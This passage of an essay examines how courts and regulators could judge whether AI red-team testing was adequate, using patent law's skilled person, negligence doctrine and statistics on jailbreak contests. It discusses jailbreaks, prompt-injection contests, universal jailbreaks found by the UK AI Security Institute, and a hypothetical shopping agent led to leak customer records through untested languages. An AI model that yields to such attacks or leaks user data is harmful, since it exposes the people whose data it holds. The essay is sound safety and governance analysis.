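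Such details can change the conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three developers' reports from spring 2025. OpenAI had reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test, using a format with one correct answer per question. But in the harder format that the test's designers recommend, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation.

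McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for benchmarks and warn that it is not sufficient for red-team exercises. The additions it would need depend on the result being reported. Red-teaming often provides what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", which the notional red-teamer can repeat with little more than the prompts and the right version of the system. To repeat a search that found nothing, she needs to know where the testers looked, for how long, and which lines of attack they abandoned.

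Even then she may not get the same numbers. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes. The institutes used the same scenarios, scoring criteria, three agents and grading model, but each built its own testing software. On Singapore's six scenarios, one agent was fully correct and fully safe in 58 percent of runs on Singapore's software and 35 percent on Korea's. The reporting test should therefore require enough detail for her to carry out the same procedure and to look for the cause if her results differ.

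As in patent law, using the same skilled person for every test prevents a developer from changing her skill level to suit each one. A developer would prefer a mediocre red-teamer as the standard for conduct and discovery, because the evaluators would compare well with her, and a brilliant one for reporting, because she could reconstruct the evaluation from a few lines.

### The customer-service agent

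Suppose an online retailer builds an agent that answers customers' questions and can look up their orders. An outside team tests it for twenty working days in English, French and Spanish, the languages of the retailer's shops, and finds no serious flaw. The retailer approves release on 2 November 2026. Three weeks later a user writes to the agent in Amharic, which nobody had tested, and gets it to reveal other customers' names, addresses and orders.

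Under the conduct test, the judge first considers whether the notional red-teamer would have looked for leaks at all. The red-teamer clearly would have. In a delivery-tracking scenario that Baek and colleagues ran on Singapore's software, two of the three agents did the customer's task perfectly in all ten runs but never met all the safety criteria. It is less clear whether she would have tested languages beyond the shop's three. The retailer could argue that it never offered service in Amharic, but the underlying model can read Amharic, and an attacker can choose any language the model reads.

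The work would also have taken little effort. She could fill a test database with invented customers, machine-translate her best attacks, and use a script to search the replies for the invented phone numbers. Ten extra languages might take a day or two of the twenty. Given the published warnings, the team probably fails the conduct test. Its best defense is that research papers show what researchers do, and commercial testers may ordinarily do less.

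The discovery test could still come out in the team's favour. Suppose the agent reads 100 languages besides the three, leaks records in five of them, and always leaks when a competent tester tries one of those five. If the notional red-teamer picks ten languages at random, her chance of including at least one of the five is

1 − (95/100 × 94/99 × … × 86/91) ≈ 42 percent.

The skilled red-teamer would more likely than not have missed the flaw too. It was obvious that she should try other languages, but not which ones. The languages were finite, like the pedal designer's options in *KSR*, but the results of trying them were not predictable. The answer also depends on her budget. If an ordinary tester in November 2026 would have let the script run through all 100 languages, she would certainly have found the leak.

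For the reporting test, suppose the team published a full log of the languages, prompts, model version, tools and hours. The notional red-teamer could repeat the evaluation from that log, so the report passes. If the team had written only that it tested the agent "in multiple languages", the report would have failed. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) recommends that a developer who makes a safety claim about a language describe the test data for that language rather than rely on a total such as "14 languages".

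Changing a few facts would reverse all three answers. Suppose the team had tried ten extra languages at random and found no leaks, though the agent leaked in 20 of the 100 languages, and had published only a one-paragraph summary. The skilled red-teamer would have run the same test, with about a 90 percent chance of finding a leak, so the team's failure to find one would have been bad luck.

| | Conduct: did they do what she would have done? | Discovery: would she have found it? | Reporting: could she repeat it? |
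|---|---|---|---|
| Three languages tested, leaks in 5 of 100 others, full log | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Ten more tested, leaks in 20 of 100, short summary | Yes | Probably | No |

Conduct is the best guide to adequacy, which depends on how well the evaluators worked and not on their luck. A regulator could reasonably object to the careless team in the top row even though better work would probably not have prevented the leak. A court deciding whether the testing caused the harm would care more about whether better testing would have discovered the problem.

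### The argument for the standard

The claim that the notional red-teamer can settle whether an evaluation was adequate rests on five premises.

1. Adequacy needs a measure outside the developer's own judgement.
2. A notional expert can supply one.
3. Red-teaming has enough shared knowledge to define her.
4. An evaluation that meets her standard is adequate.
5. Different judges would apply her standard alike.

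Premise 1 has the most support. A developer that wants to release a product has a reason to stop testing early. Gaikwad observes that developers usually fix the set of harms in advance, so even an honest developer will not test for a harm it forgot. The retailer's outside evaluators still tested only the languages that the retailer had in mind, so comparing their work with the retailer's own plan would have shown nothing wrong.

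The main evidence for premise 2 is that patent law has used such a person since the doorknob case. An imagined expert can also be applied to systems that a checklist did not anticipate. Nobody writing a checklist in 2024 would have known what a shopping agent in 2026 could look up, but a witness can testify to what a competent tester would have tried on it. Because this expert is imaginary, the standard does not fall when a developer hires weak testers.

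Premise 3 has become easier to defend since Feffer and colleagues found no consensus in 2024. ISO/IEC, the partnership of two international standards bodies, is developing a red-teaming specification that covers terminology, attack vectors and methods for planning and carrying out a test. SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) still listed it as under development in January. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted practices for the related subject of automated benchmarks. These drafts show that practitioners think they have something to write down, though they may not yet agree on it. The premise does not require full agreement, because testers can know the same attacks and tools while disagreeing about when to stop. But someone judging whether a test was adequate often needs to know when a competent tester would have stopped, and shared knowledge of attacks is not enough to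 determine that.

The case for premise 4 rests partly on fairness, since nobody can reasonably demand more than competent work with proper resources. It is also partly true by design, because the skilled red-teamer is defined as having the resources the decision requires. But some decisions may require more evidence than any test can give. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the most that a single result can change what someone should believe. In a simple version, suppose a flawed model would cause the harm in a fraction *h* of independent trials and a sound model never would. A clean result in *n* trials then multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 1/(1 − *h*)ⁿ. With 300 trials, the factor is about 20 if *h* is 1 percent, but only 1.003 if *h* is one in 100,000.

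Kaur audited eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones. A skilled red-teamer can improve the odds by aiming at likely weak points, which raises *h*, but sometimes she cannot raise it enough. Premise 4 therefore holds only if the standard requires her to recognise when a clean result would prove too little and to say so, however well she ran the tests.

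The case for premise 5 is that judges would at least answer the same question from the same kinds of evidence, and would have to give reasons that others could check. Experience with STREAM is mildly encouraging. Its designers had five people score two reports using a late draft, then clarified the wording. When Reed and colleagues applied the finished version, they still found some subjective judgement unavoidable. For most evaluations, two analysts scored independently, all three authors then met to resolve disagreements, and only a few cases needed a majority vote. But these scorers were judging what a document contained, while a judge applying the conduct test has to decide what a competent person would have tried next. Nobody has yet measured how often judges would agree about that.

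## How the standard differs from reasonable care, professional custom and the state of the art

A tort lawyer could object that courts already have a hypothetical red-teamer to use as a standard and don't need another from patent law. Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness, and courts applying it already compare a surgeon or an engineer with ordinary members of their profession. It applies to AI developers without any new statute. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a company that releases a system without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it. Within months, a criminal uses the system to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the company could plausibly be liable under existing American law.

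### Ordinary prudence and ordinary skill

Negligence law starts from the reasonable person, who takes the care that someone of ordinary prudence would take in the same circumstances. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, illustrate this with *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837. The defendant's neighbours had repeatedly warned him that his hayrick might catch fire. It did, and he had to pay for the damage to nearby buildings. His sincere belief that they were wrong was no defence, because a prudent person would have listened. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, expects courts to apply the reasonable-person standard to people who build AI models, holding unpaid hobbyists and paid experts to the same level of care, as they do teenagers and racing drivers on public roads.

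A stricter rule covers skilled work. Under section 299A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, anyone who practises a profession or trade must use the skill and knowledge that its members in good standing normally have. The rule changes if the person claims more or less skill than that, so an evaluator who advertises exceptional expertise may have to meet a higher standard.

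English courts give professionals more room to disagree. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy after his doctor gave him no relaxant drug. Doctors were then divided about the drug. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors reject it, and the jury found for the hospital. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis, which requires the experts to have weighed the risks against the benefits. In rare cases, a judge may therefore reject what respectable doctors believe.

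Suppose half of all good red-teamers would run scripted tests on a shopping agent in a hundred languages, while the other half would spend the same time on long conversations with it in three. Under *Bolam*, a team could follow either school if that school had sensible reasons. A patent court can't leave the disagreement open, because it has to decide whether a single skilled person would have arrived at the invention, even if experts disagree about what she would have tried.

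The objection therefore succeeds against the conduct test, which already excuses a team that took a different approach if competent testers would respect it. That test is close to *Bolam*, and patent law adds almost nothing to it. The person skilled in the art is more useful for the discovery and reporting tests, which need one settled account of what a tester knew and could do. A negligence court applies something like the discovery test when it asks whether better testing would have prevented the harm, but it can do so only after somebody has been hurt. As Choi points out, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has not committed the tort of negligence. An auditor or regulator, however, has to judge the testing before anything goes wrong.

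It is also uncertain whether American courts would treat red-teamers as professionals. Hurwitz and Lu note that the professional standard mostly applies to self-regulating professions, whose members need a licence and can lose it. AI engineers have no such system. Their closest comparison is a medical device company's representative who advises surgeons during an operation. The representative isn't a licensed doctor, which counts against applying the professional standard, but may know more about the device than anyone else in the room, which makes a lower standard hard to defend.

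Choi nevertheless thinks that professional custom may suit AI better than a single reasonableness standard, because practices are changing quickly and developers disagree about them. Courts would tolerate minority schools of thought while still punishing obviously unacceptable work, and experts would have to explain in public what the custom is. That public explanation would be a real benefit, but deferring to custom makes most sense where a profession has learned from long experience, and AI red-teaming has had little time for that. If a few companies do most of the red-teaming, deferring to custom would also let them set the standard by which courts judge them.

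### When a whole trade is careless

The best-known warning against relying on custom is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeal. Tugboats without working radio receivers missed reports of an approaching storm. Some tugs carried radios, but this was not a general custom. Judge Learned Hand held the owners negligent anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but he would not let an industry set its own test. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains the result by comparing the cost of a radio with the cost of the lost cargo.

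Patent law has no equivalent of this rule. The trial court in *KSR* determined the skill of a pedal designer without asking whether pedal designers should have been better educated, because the purpose was to find out what the field could already do. If a field is not very skilled, more of its inventions deserve patents, and nobody gets hurt as a result.

In AI safety, a low level of ordinary skill is dangerous. Suppose that every commercial team tested agents only in English, although translation cost almost nothing. A judge who defined ordinary skill by actual practice would have to find them all competent, even though *The T.J. Hooper* allows a court to find a whole trade careless. The notional red-teamer therefore needs a minimum level of skill that does not depend on what other testers do, and that minimum has to come from negligence law or a regulator.

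### How much testing to buy

Hand later put the comparison of cost and risk into a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard to look after it, and sank. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the loss *L* if it did, and the burden *B* of taking precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

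*B* < *P* × *L*.

For a decision about further testing, *P* is the amount by which the testing would reduce the probability of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can pay a competent team $200,000 to test a model for one more week. There is a 5 percent chance that the model still has a serious flaw. The team has a 40 percent chance of finding the flaw in a week if it exists, and the developer would then fix it. Otherwise the flaw will cause $20 million of harm. The extra week prevents an expected loss of

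0.05 × 0.40 × $20 million = $400,000,

which is twice its cost, so the developer should buy it. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 3.1 percent. A second week, with the same chance of success, is then worth about $245,000, and the developer should buy that too. After another clean result, a third week is worth only about $149,000, and the developer can reasonably stop.

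Now suppose the flaw would cause only $2 million of harm. Even the first extra week of testing would be worth $40,000, and the developer could release the model without that week. The testers are equally good in both cases, so their ability cannot determine how much testing the developer must do.

The testers' ability still affects the calculation. If the developer hires a team with only a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw, the first extra week reduces the expected loss by $100,000, which is less than the week costs. A developer could therefore hire weak testers and truthfully say that more of their work was not worth paying for. A judge can block this argument by using the notional red-teamer's 40 percent chance instead. This is probably the most useful role for the standard in a negligence case, although a court could get a similar figure by asking what an ordinary professional would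 achieve.

The reasonable person weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk, whereas the skilled person in patent law only knows things and combines them. She never has to decide whether the danger of leaving out an expensive experiment justifies running it, so the standard based on her doesn't supply the cost of a test or the size of the loss it might prevent. The notional red-teamer avoids this difficulty only because the judge assumes she has whatever resources the safety decision called for. The judge must first weigh cost against risk to work out what those resources are.

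The formula is least helpful for catastrophic risks. Suppose a flaw would cause $20 billion of harm. The same week of testing prevents an expected loss of $800,000 if the chance that the flaw exists is one in 10,000, so the developer must buy it, but only $80,000 if the chance is one in 100,000, in which case the developer need not. No developer can tell those two probabilities apart. Liability is also a weak incentive at this scale. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a company cannot pay damages greater than its resources, and they prefer regulation for such cases. Regulators often avoid the arithmetic by requiring a stated level of practice.

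### Ordinary skill and the state of the art

The European Union has chosen a standard that sounds much higher than ordinary skill. The safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written by independent experts, defines Article 55's phrase "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as what providers of the riskiest models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks. Signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

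In European patent law, by contrast, "state of the art" means prior art. A forgotten paper from 1985 belongs to the prior art, but under the code it would be state of the art only if it were still at the forefront.

Although the code is voluntary, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. CSET judges that the chapter's minimum standard goes far beyond current industry practice. If so, a tester who only followed ordinary industry practice would fall short of it. American negligence law may be less demanding, since Choi would not expect the reasonable modeler to use cutting-edge research, especially if it is not well established in practice. An evaluation that satisfies an American jury could therefore still breach a developer's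 duty in Europe.

German law offers a way to rank these levels. *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) arose when a farm owner challenged the licence for a nuclear reactor planned nearby. The Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether the Atomic Energy Act was too vague in requiring every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The court upheld the Act and distinguished three ways a statute can refer to technical progress.

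The lowest level is generally recognised technical rules. A court only has to find out what most working technicians think, but the rules lag behind new technology. The middle level is the state of the art, which includes methods that have not yet won general recognition. KAN (2021), a German body concerned with workplace safety and technical standards, describes it as advanced methods, with particular attention to comparable ones that have succeeded in practice. This level is more up to date, but the facts are harder for a court to establish. The highest level adds existing scientific knowledge, so legal requirements have to change with research as well as engineering.

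| German level | What a court has to establish | Closest standard for AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised technical rules | What most practitioners accept | Ordinary skill, and roughly the code's "best practice" |
| State of the art | What the most advanced workable methods are | The code's "state of the art", if methods must be feasible |
| Science and technology | What current research shows | The code's "state of the art", read literally |

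The skilled person does not fit on a single level. Her ability and common general knowledge belong on the lowest, but the prior art includes all published research, however new. A red-teamer modelled on her could find last month's paper on a new attack, but her ordinary ability would determine whether she thought to look for it and could make the attack work.

Ordinary skill might be enough for a retailer's chatbot, but it looks too low for the most dangerous models. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the acceptable probability of a reactor accident must fall as the possible harm becomes more serious, and the same reasoning applies here. The standard could require forefront methods and ordinary skill in using them, which fits Article 55's wording on protocols and tools. The gap between ordinary skill and the forefront may also be small in a specialised field, as it was for the sulfur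 chemists in *Environmental Designs*.

Somebody still has to identify the forefront. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the AI Act nor the code explains how to do it. It argues that the wider community of experts should decide, not the providers alone. A method would qualify if it is feasible, if its benefits are in proportion to its burden, and if outsiders can check the claims made for it. Requiring feasibility is sensible, though it moves the code's standard down towards the middle German level. The Future Society's summary of the memo, published under the same title (2026), recommends that the AI Office keep a register of methods that currently qualify. A dated register would also give a later judge good evidence of what was available when a developer released its model.

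### AI standards in court

Written standards for AI testing will eventually come before judges and juries, and scholars disagree about how much they will count. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported American decisions on technologies from railroads to digital platforms. Complying with a standard almost never settled a case, and failing to comply was rarely enough to lose one. Often the actual dispute was over whether an expert could use the standard in testimony. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat AI standards the same way, as evidence of what was feasible or reasonable but not as a definition of the developer's duty. They argue, with good reason, that AI standards will carry even less authority than older ones because organisations are writing them before accidents have shown which precautions work. Their sample was fairly small, however, and few of the cases could concern AI.

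Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through tort law. American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, so failing to follow a framework such as NIST's for managing AI risk could count against a developer even if no statute requires it. Van der Merwe and colleagues support part of this argument, reporting that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

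The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A document that helps a jury find a company negligent has legal force in the ordinary sense, even if it doesn't define the duty. But under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can find a whole industry careless, so it can also find the industry's written standard inadequate, which limits what a developer can gain by complying. Hurwitz and Lu better describe what happens at trial. A court would probably also treat testimony about the notional red-teamer as evidence, unless a legislature gave her more authority, as some American statutes do for product standards by presuming that a product that meets them is not defective.

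Early cases have not settled the point. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot system, the judge let the company rely on an engineering society's classification of driving automation as evidence. In August 2025, the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* dealt more closely with the safety of a general chatbot. The claim, brought after a death, concerned a minor's relationship with an AI companion and the company's alleged failure to build in protections. In May 2025 a federal district court refused to treat the chatbot's output as categorically protected speech at that early stage, and let key claims proceed. According to Hurwitz and Lu, reports in January 2026 described mediated settlements in *Garcia* and related suits, with undisclosed terms that still needed court approval. Neither the May ruling nor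 a settlement would establish how thoroughly the company should have tested its product.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California court. They alleged, among other things, that the company had compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week. A jury assessing that allegation could use evidence about a competent red-teamer to estimate what the missing weeks of testing would have revealed, but it would still have to decide whether a reasonable company would have waited for them.

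## Whether ordinary skill is enough against the ablest attacker

Patent law can safely disregard the most gifted engineers. If an invention would have been obvious to the best engineer in a field but not to an ordinary one, the inventor still gets the patent. The law deliberately defines the skilled person as uninventive, apart from the ordinary creativity that *KSR* allowed. But the most skilled attackers will try to break an AI system that anyone can use, and a single success may be enough to cause harm. According to Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026), an outside researcher got past the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in under 48 hours.

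The most serious objection to the notional red-teamer may be that she has only ordinary skill. On this view, even if judges could agree that she would have found nothing, the system might not be safe enough against the ablest attacker.

### Five thousand attackers

The objection doesn't even need a genius. Suppose a released system has a serious flaw, and *N* people try to find it. Each has the same chance *q* of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that they all fail is (1 − *q*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

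1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

If 5,000 attackers each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 99 percent. A competent tester with an even chance of finding the same flaw before release would be 500 times as likely to find it as any one attacker, but still much less likely than the crowd. Her chance would exceed the crowd's only if each attacker's chance were below about one in 7,200.

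The same formula applies if one person in 1,000 is certain to succeed and the rest are certain to fail, provided the 5,000 people are drawn at random from the population. A developer can therefore face the same risk from many mediocre attackers as from a few brilliant ones.

Independence is a strong assumption. It means that, once we know the flaw is there, learning that one attacker failed doesn't change our estimate of the next attacker's chances. Real attackers read the same papers and start with the same tricks. Suppose the 5,000 fall into 50 groups of 100, everyone in a group tries the same thing, and each group has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success. The chance that anyone succeeds drops to about 5 percent. The average number of successful attackers is still five, but usually nobody succeeds, and occasionally a whole group of 100 does.

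Once one attacker succeeds, shared knowledge lets those who failed copy the method. Developers can respond too. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5 returned with a filter that blocks the technique behind recent US export controls in over 99 percent of cases. That is a large improvement, but if 1 percent of attempts still worked, someone making a hundred independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once.

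Attackers and the tester also have some knowledge in common, which weakens the objection somewhat. Suppose known methods expose half of all serious flaws, and the tester finds all of those but none of the others, which require a new idea that each attacker has a one-in-10,000 chance of having. The tester still has an even chance of finding any given flaw, but the 5,000 attackers now have only a 39 percent chance of finding one she missed. Competent testing removes the flaws that a crowd would find most easily, but few developers would be satisfied with a 39 percent risk.

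### How results vary with the tester

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 provides the clearest evidence on expert skill. The institute, a government body, has experts attack the safeguards of leading AI systems. In every system they tested, they found a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of malicious requests. In tests on biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes to find one for one system and more than 7 hours for another released six months later, about 40 times as long.

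Ordinary skill would probably have been enough to break the first system but not the second. The first had a publicly known weakness, which the notional red-teamer could have looked up and used. The second required a new attack, and she might well have failed there, even though she can adapt and combine known attacks. The institute expects that a novice would have taken far longer than its expert.

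The time needed also depends on the type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the institute's times as 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Decoder reports that in 2026 the institute took 6 hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All of these times fit within an expert's working day. But they measure only how long it takes to make a model comply, and the institute warns that a compliant answer may be wrong or useless to a novice.

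Public exercises show how results vary among many participants. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest against 22 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest against 13. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 400 days of attempts at 30 challenges on a free practice site.

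| Exercise | Participants | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 |
| Mulla and colleagues | 1,674 | 214,271 | 4,214 |

The crowds made every model fail, although only 2 to 3.5 percent of attempts succeeded. In the 2025 contest, every model eventually failed in every way the organisers had specified. In the 2026 contest, even the most resistant model failed in about 0.5 percent of some 12,000 attempts. Successes kept coming at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas.

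The 50 most active participants in the 2026 contest, about 11 percent of the total, made about 88 percent of the attempts and had about 88 percent of the successes. Since the two shares are nearly equal, these people apparently didn't succeed much more often per attempt than everyone else. They made many more attempts, perhaps because they were good at attacking. One participant, however, supplied 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and 9 of the models. Dziemian and colleagues add that contestants may have arrived at similar attacks because they knew the same techniques, so the 464 contestants were not all independent attackers.

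A smaller contest illustrates the objection best. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on ten days of challenges with 217 active players. About 98 percent finished the introductory task, but only about 34 percent, or some 74 people, solved the last one. The typical player failed it, so a judge who used that player as the standard would have excused a tester for missing something that dozens of others found within ten days.

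Tools matter too. On the practice site, 41.1 percent of users never solved a challenge. Only about 5 percent of users automated any of their work, but those who did so on a challenge solved it in 69.5 percent of cases, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked by hand. The ordinary practice was therefore not the most successful one. This doesn't prove that automation would help a weak tester. Users who could write a script were probably better to begin with, and Mulla and colleagues classed any session of more than 1,000 requests as automated, so some of the advantage may come from persistence.

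Developers can automate on a much larger scale. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours (about 80 years) of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks, in addition to human experts and outside testers. This figure measures effort, but a judge would still need to know how likely such a search is to find a flaw.

None of these studies compared novices, ordinary professionals and experts on the same system with equal time and access, which is the comparison a judge would most want. The contests also differ from real attacks. Dziemian and colleagues showed contestants the agent's conversation and the exact action to aim for, and asked some vendors to switch off extra filters. Real attackers would usually find the task harder, but they could continue for longer than the contest's three weeks.

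### What a clean result proves

Suppose an excellent tester runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the system failed in 1 percent of such trials, the chance of a clean run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5 percent. One percent is therefore roughly the highest failure rate consistent with this result at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For *n* clean trials, this upper bound is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

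A 1 percent bound on the failure rate is much less reassuring when 5,000 people each make one attempt, because at that rate at least one of them would almost certainly succeed. The tester would need about 21,600 clean trials to rule out a failure rate that gives the crowd an even chance of at least one success, and about 292,000 to rule out a rate that gives it a 5 percent chance.

A red-teamer's skill cannot reduce these numbers if her trials are just like the attackers' attempts. Skill helps if her attacks are more likely than theirs to expose the flaw, but then the bound applies only to her attacks. Turning it into a bound on the attackers' attempts requires estimating how much better she is.

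Independent trials are also rarer than they look. Kaur counts a hundred messages from an expert as one trial if the expert chose each in light of the last reply. A second trial would require someone to start again without the notes from the first. Prompts written in advance often overlap too, because people write many of them from one template. If the prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, Kaur's approximate correction divides their number by 1.9. Three hundred prompts then count as about 158 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to about 1.9 percent.

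### The evidential ceiling

Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the limit on how far one result can change someone's beliefs. It depends on the testing budget, and calculating it for a fixed set of prompts takes four steps.

1. Choose two possibilities to compare: the model does harm at a rate *p*, or at an acceptable rate of half that, *p*/2.
2. Work out the chance of a clean result under each. In *n* independent trials, these are (1 − *p*)ⁿ and (1 − *p*/2)ⁿ.
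3. Divide the first by the second. Multiplying the earlier odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds.
4. Set *n* to the largest number of trials the budget allows. A clean result is the most reassuring one possible, and each extra trial makes it more so, which means that this ratio is the ceiling.

If the two possibilities start out equally likely, a clean result on a suite of 520 prompts cuts the chance of the higher rate from 50 percent to about 7 percent when *p* is 1 percent (the ratio is about 0.07), but only to about 44 percent when *p* is 0.1 percent (the ratio is 0.77). Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result reduces the odds of the higher rate by less than half if *p* is below about one in 72,000.

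The developer also has to decide how much a clean result must lower the odds that the model is unsafe. Suppose those odds start even, and releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Kaur calculates that a clean result should then cut the odds by a factor of 100. This takes 915 prompts for a harm rate of 1 percent, 9,204 for 0.1 percent and 92,097 for 0.01 percent.

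Kaur audited eight evaluation suites. The smallest, XSTest, has 250 relevant prompts, AdvBench has 520, and the largest, SafetyBench, has 2,100 in the version Kaur used. The table gives the chance that a model passes without a single harmful answer, for suites of these three sizes and for a hypothetical suite of 100,000 prompts.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
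|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

To keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5 percent, a suite needs 299 prompts when the harm rate is 1 percent, and seven of the eight suites have that many. When the rate is 0.1 percent, a suite needs 2,995 prompts, and none has that many. Detecting an improvement between models is even harder. If a new model halves a harm rate of 1 percent, the suites have a 14.9 to 59.3 percent chance of detecting the change.

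These figures depend on assumed harm rates because few measurements exist. The suites also test different things. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to check whether a model refuses too often, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. The audit is therefore useful for estimating how many prompts a claim needs, but it is a poor way to rank the suites.

A tester's skill makes no difference when the prompts are fixed, so Kaur also works out a version for skilled attackers. It replaces the two harm rates with the tester's chances of success against a dangerous model and against an acceptable one. If these are 90 and 10 percent and the tester fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean prompts for a harm rate of one in 1,000. If the chances are 90 and 85 percent, the odds fall only by a factor of 1.5, so a tester who can break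 almost any model provides little evidence unless dangerous models are noticeably easier to break.

A developer can estimate the first of these chances by having the tester examine a model the developer knows is dangerous. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

### An expert or a team

A defender of the notional red-teamer could define her as an expert. Patent law offers some support, since the ordinary workers in *Environmental Designs* were highly trained chemists. A judge could define the field as attacking the safeguards of the most capable models, where even ordinary skill is rare. Organisers can find able people through open contests. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes a US exercise in which 457 people enrolled and the organisers chose the next team from the 30 highest scorers.

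Hiring an expert could reduce the risk considerably. In the earlier example, the system had a 30 percent chance of a serious flaw. A clean report from the good tester, here the expert, left a risk of about 4 percent, while one from a tester with an even chance of finding the flaw would leave about 18 percent. If attackers will find any flaw that remains, hiring the expert instead of the weaker tester removes about three-quarters of the remaining risk.

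"Expert" has no natural upper limit. If it means the ablest attacker in the world, nobody knows who that is until the attack succeeds, and the judge must again rely on hindsight. The UK AI Security Institute's experts have broken every system they tested, though one took 40 times as long as another. If a judge asked only whether an expert could break a system, all of those systems would fail. An expert standard therefore needs a time limit to tell strong safeguards from weak ones.

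Using a team also improves the odds. Five testers working independently, each with an even chance of finding a flaw, would find it about 97 percent of the time. But colleagues with the same training tend to miss the same things. Suppose no one in the field can find 30 percent of flaws, and each tester has a five-in-seven chance of finding any other. Each tester still has an even chance overall, but a team of five or even fifty would find only about 70 percent of flaws.

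Adding people who know different things would help more. A CSET researcher won a prize at a DEF CON red-teaming event for showing that a model was unsuitable for giving legal advice. The researcher concluded that a developer would need a panel of lawyers to test such a model properly, and described AI red-teaming as "still very ad-hoc" because the experts needed vary with the use.

A developer can assemble the largest red team by opening a contest to the public, which gives it the same advantage of numbers that attackers have. If each of 2,000 contestants has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a flaw, there is about an 86 percent chance that at least one will. The 2025 contest attracted almost that many people with a prize pool of $171,800, which looks like a bargain for testing a shopping agent. A contest would be a bad way to test whether a model can help build biological weapons, because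 a successful contestant might come away with the instructions.

### Ordinary skill as a floor

The last reply makes a weaker claim, treating the notional red-teamer's ordinary skill only as a minimum. An evaluation is inadequate if the evaluators did less than she would have done, but doing as much no longer shows that it was adequate.

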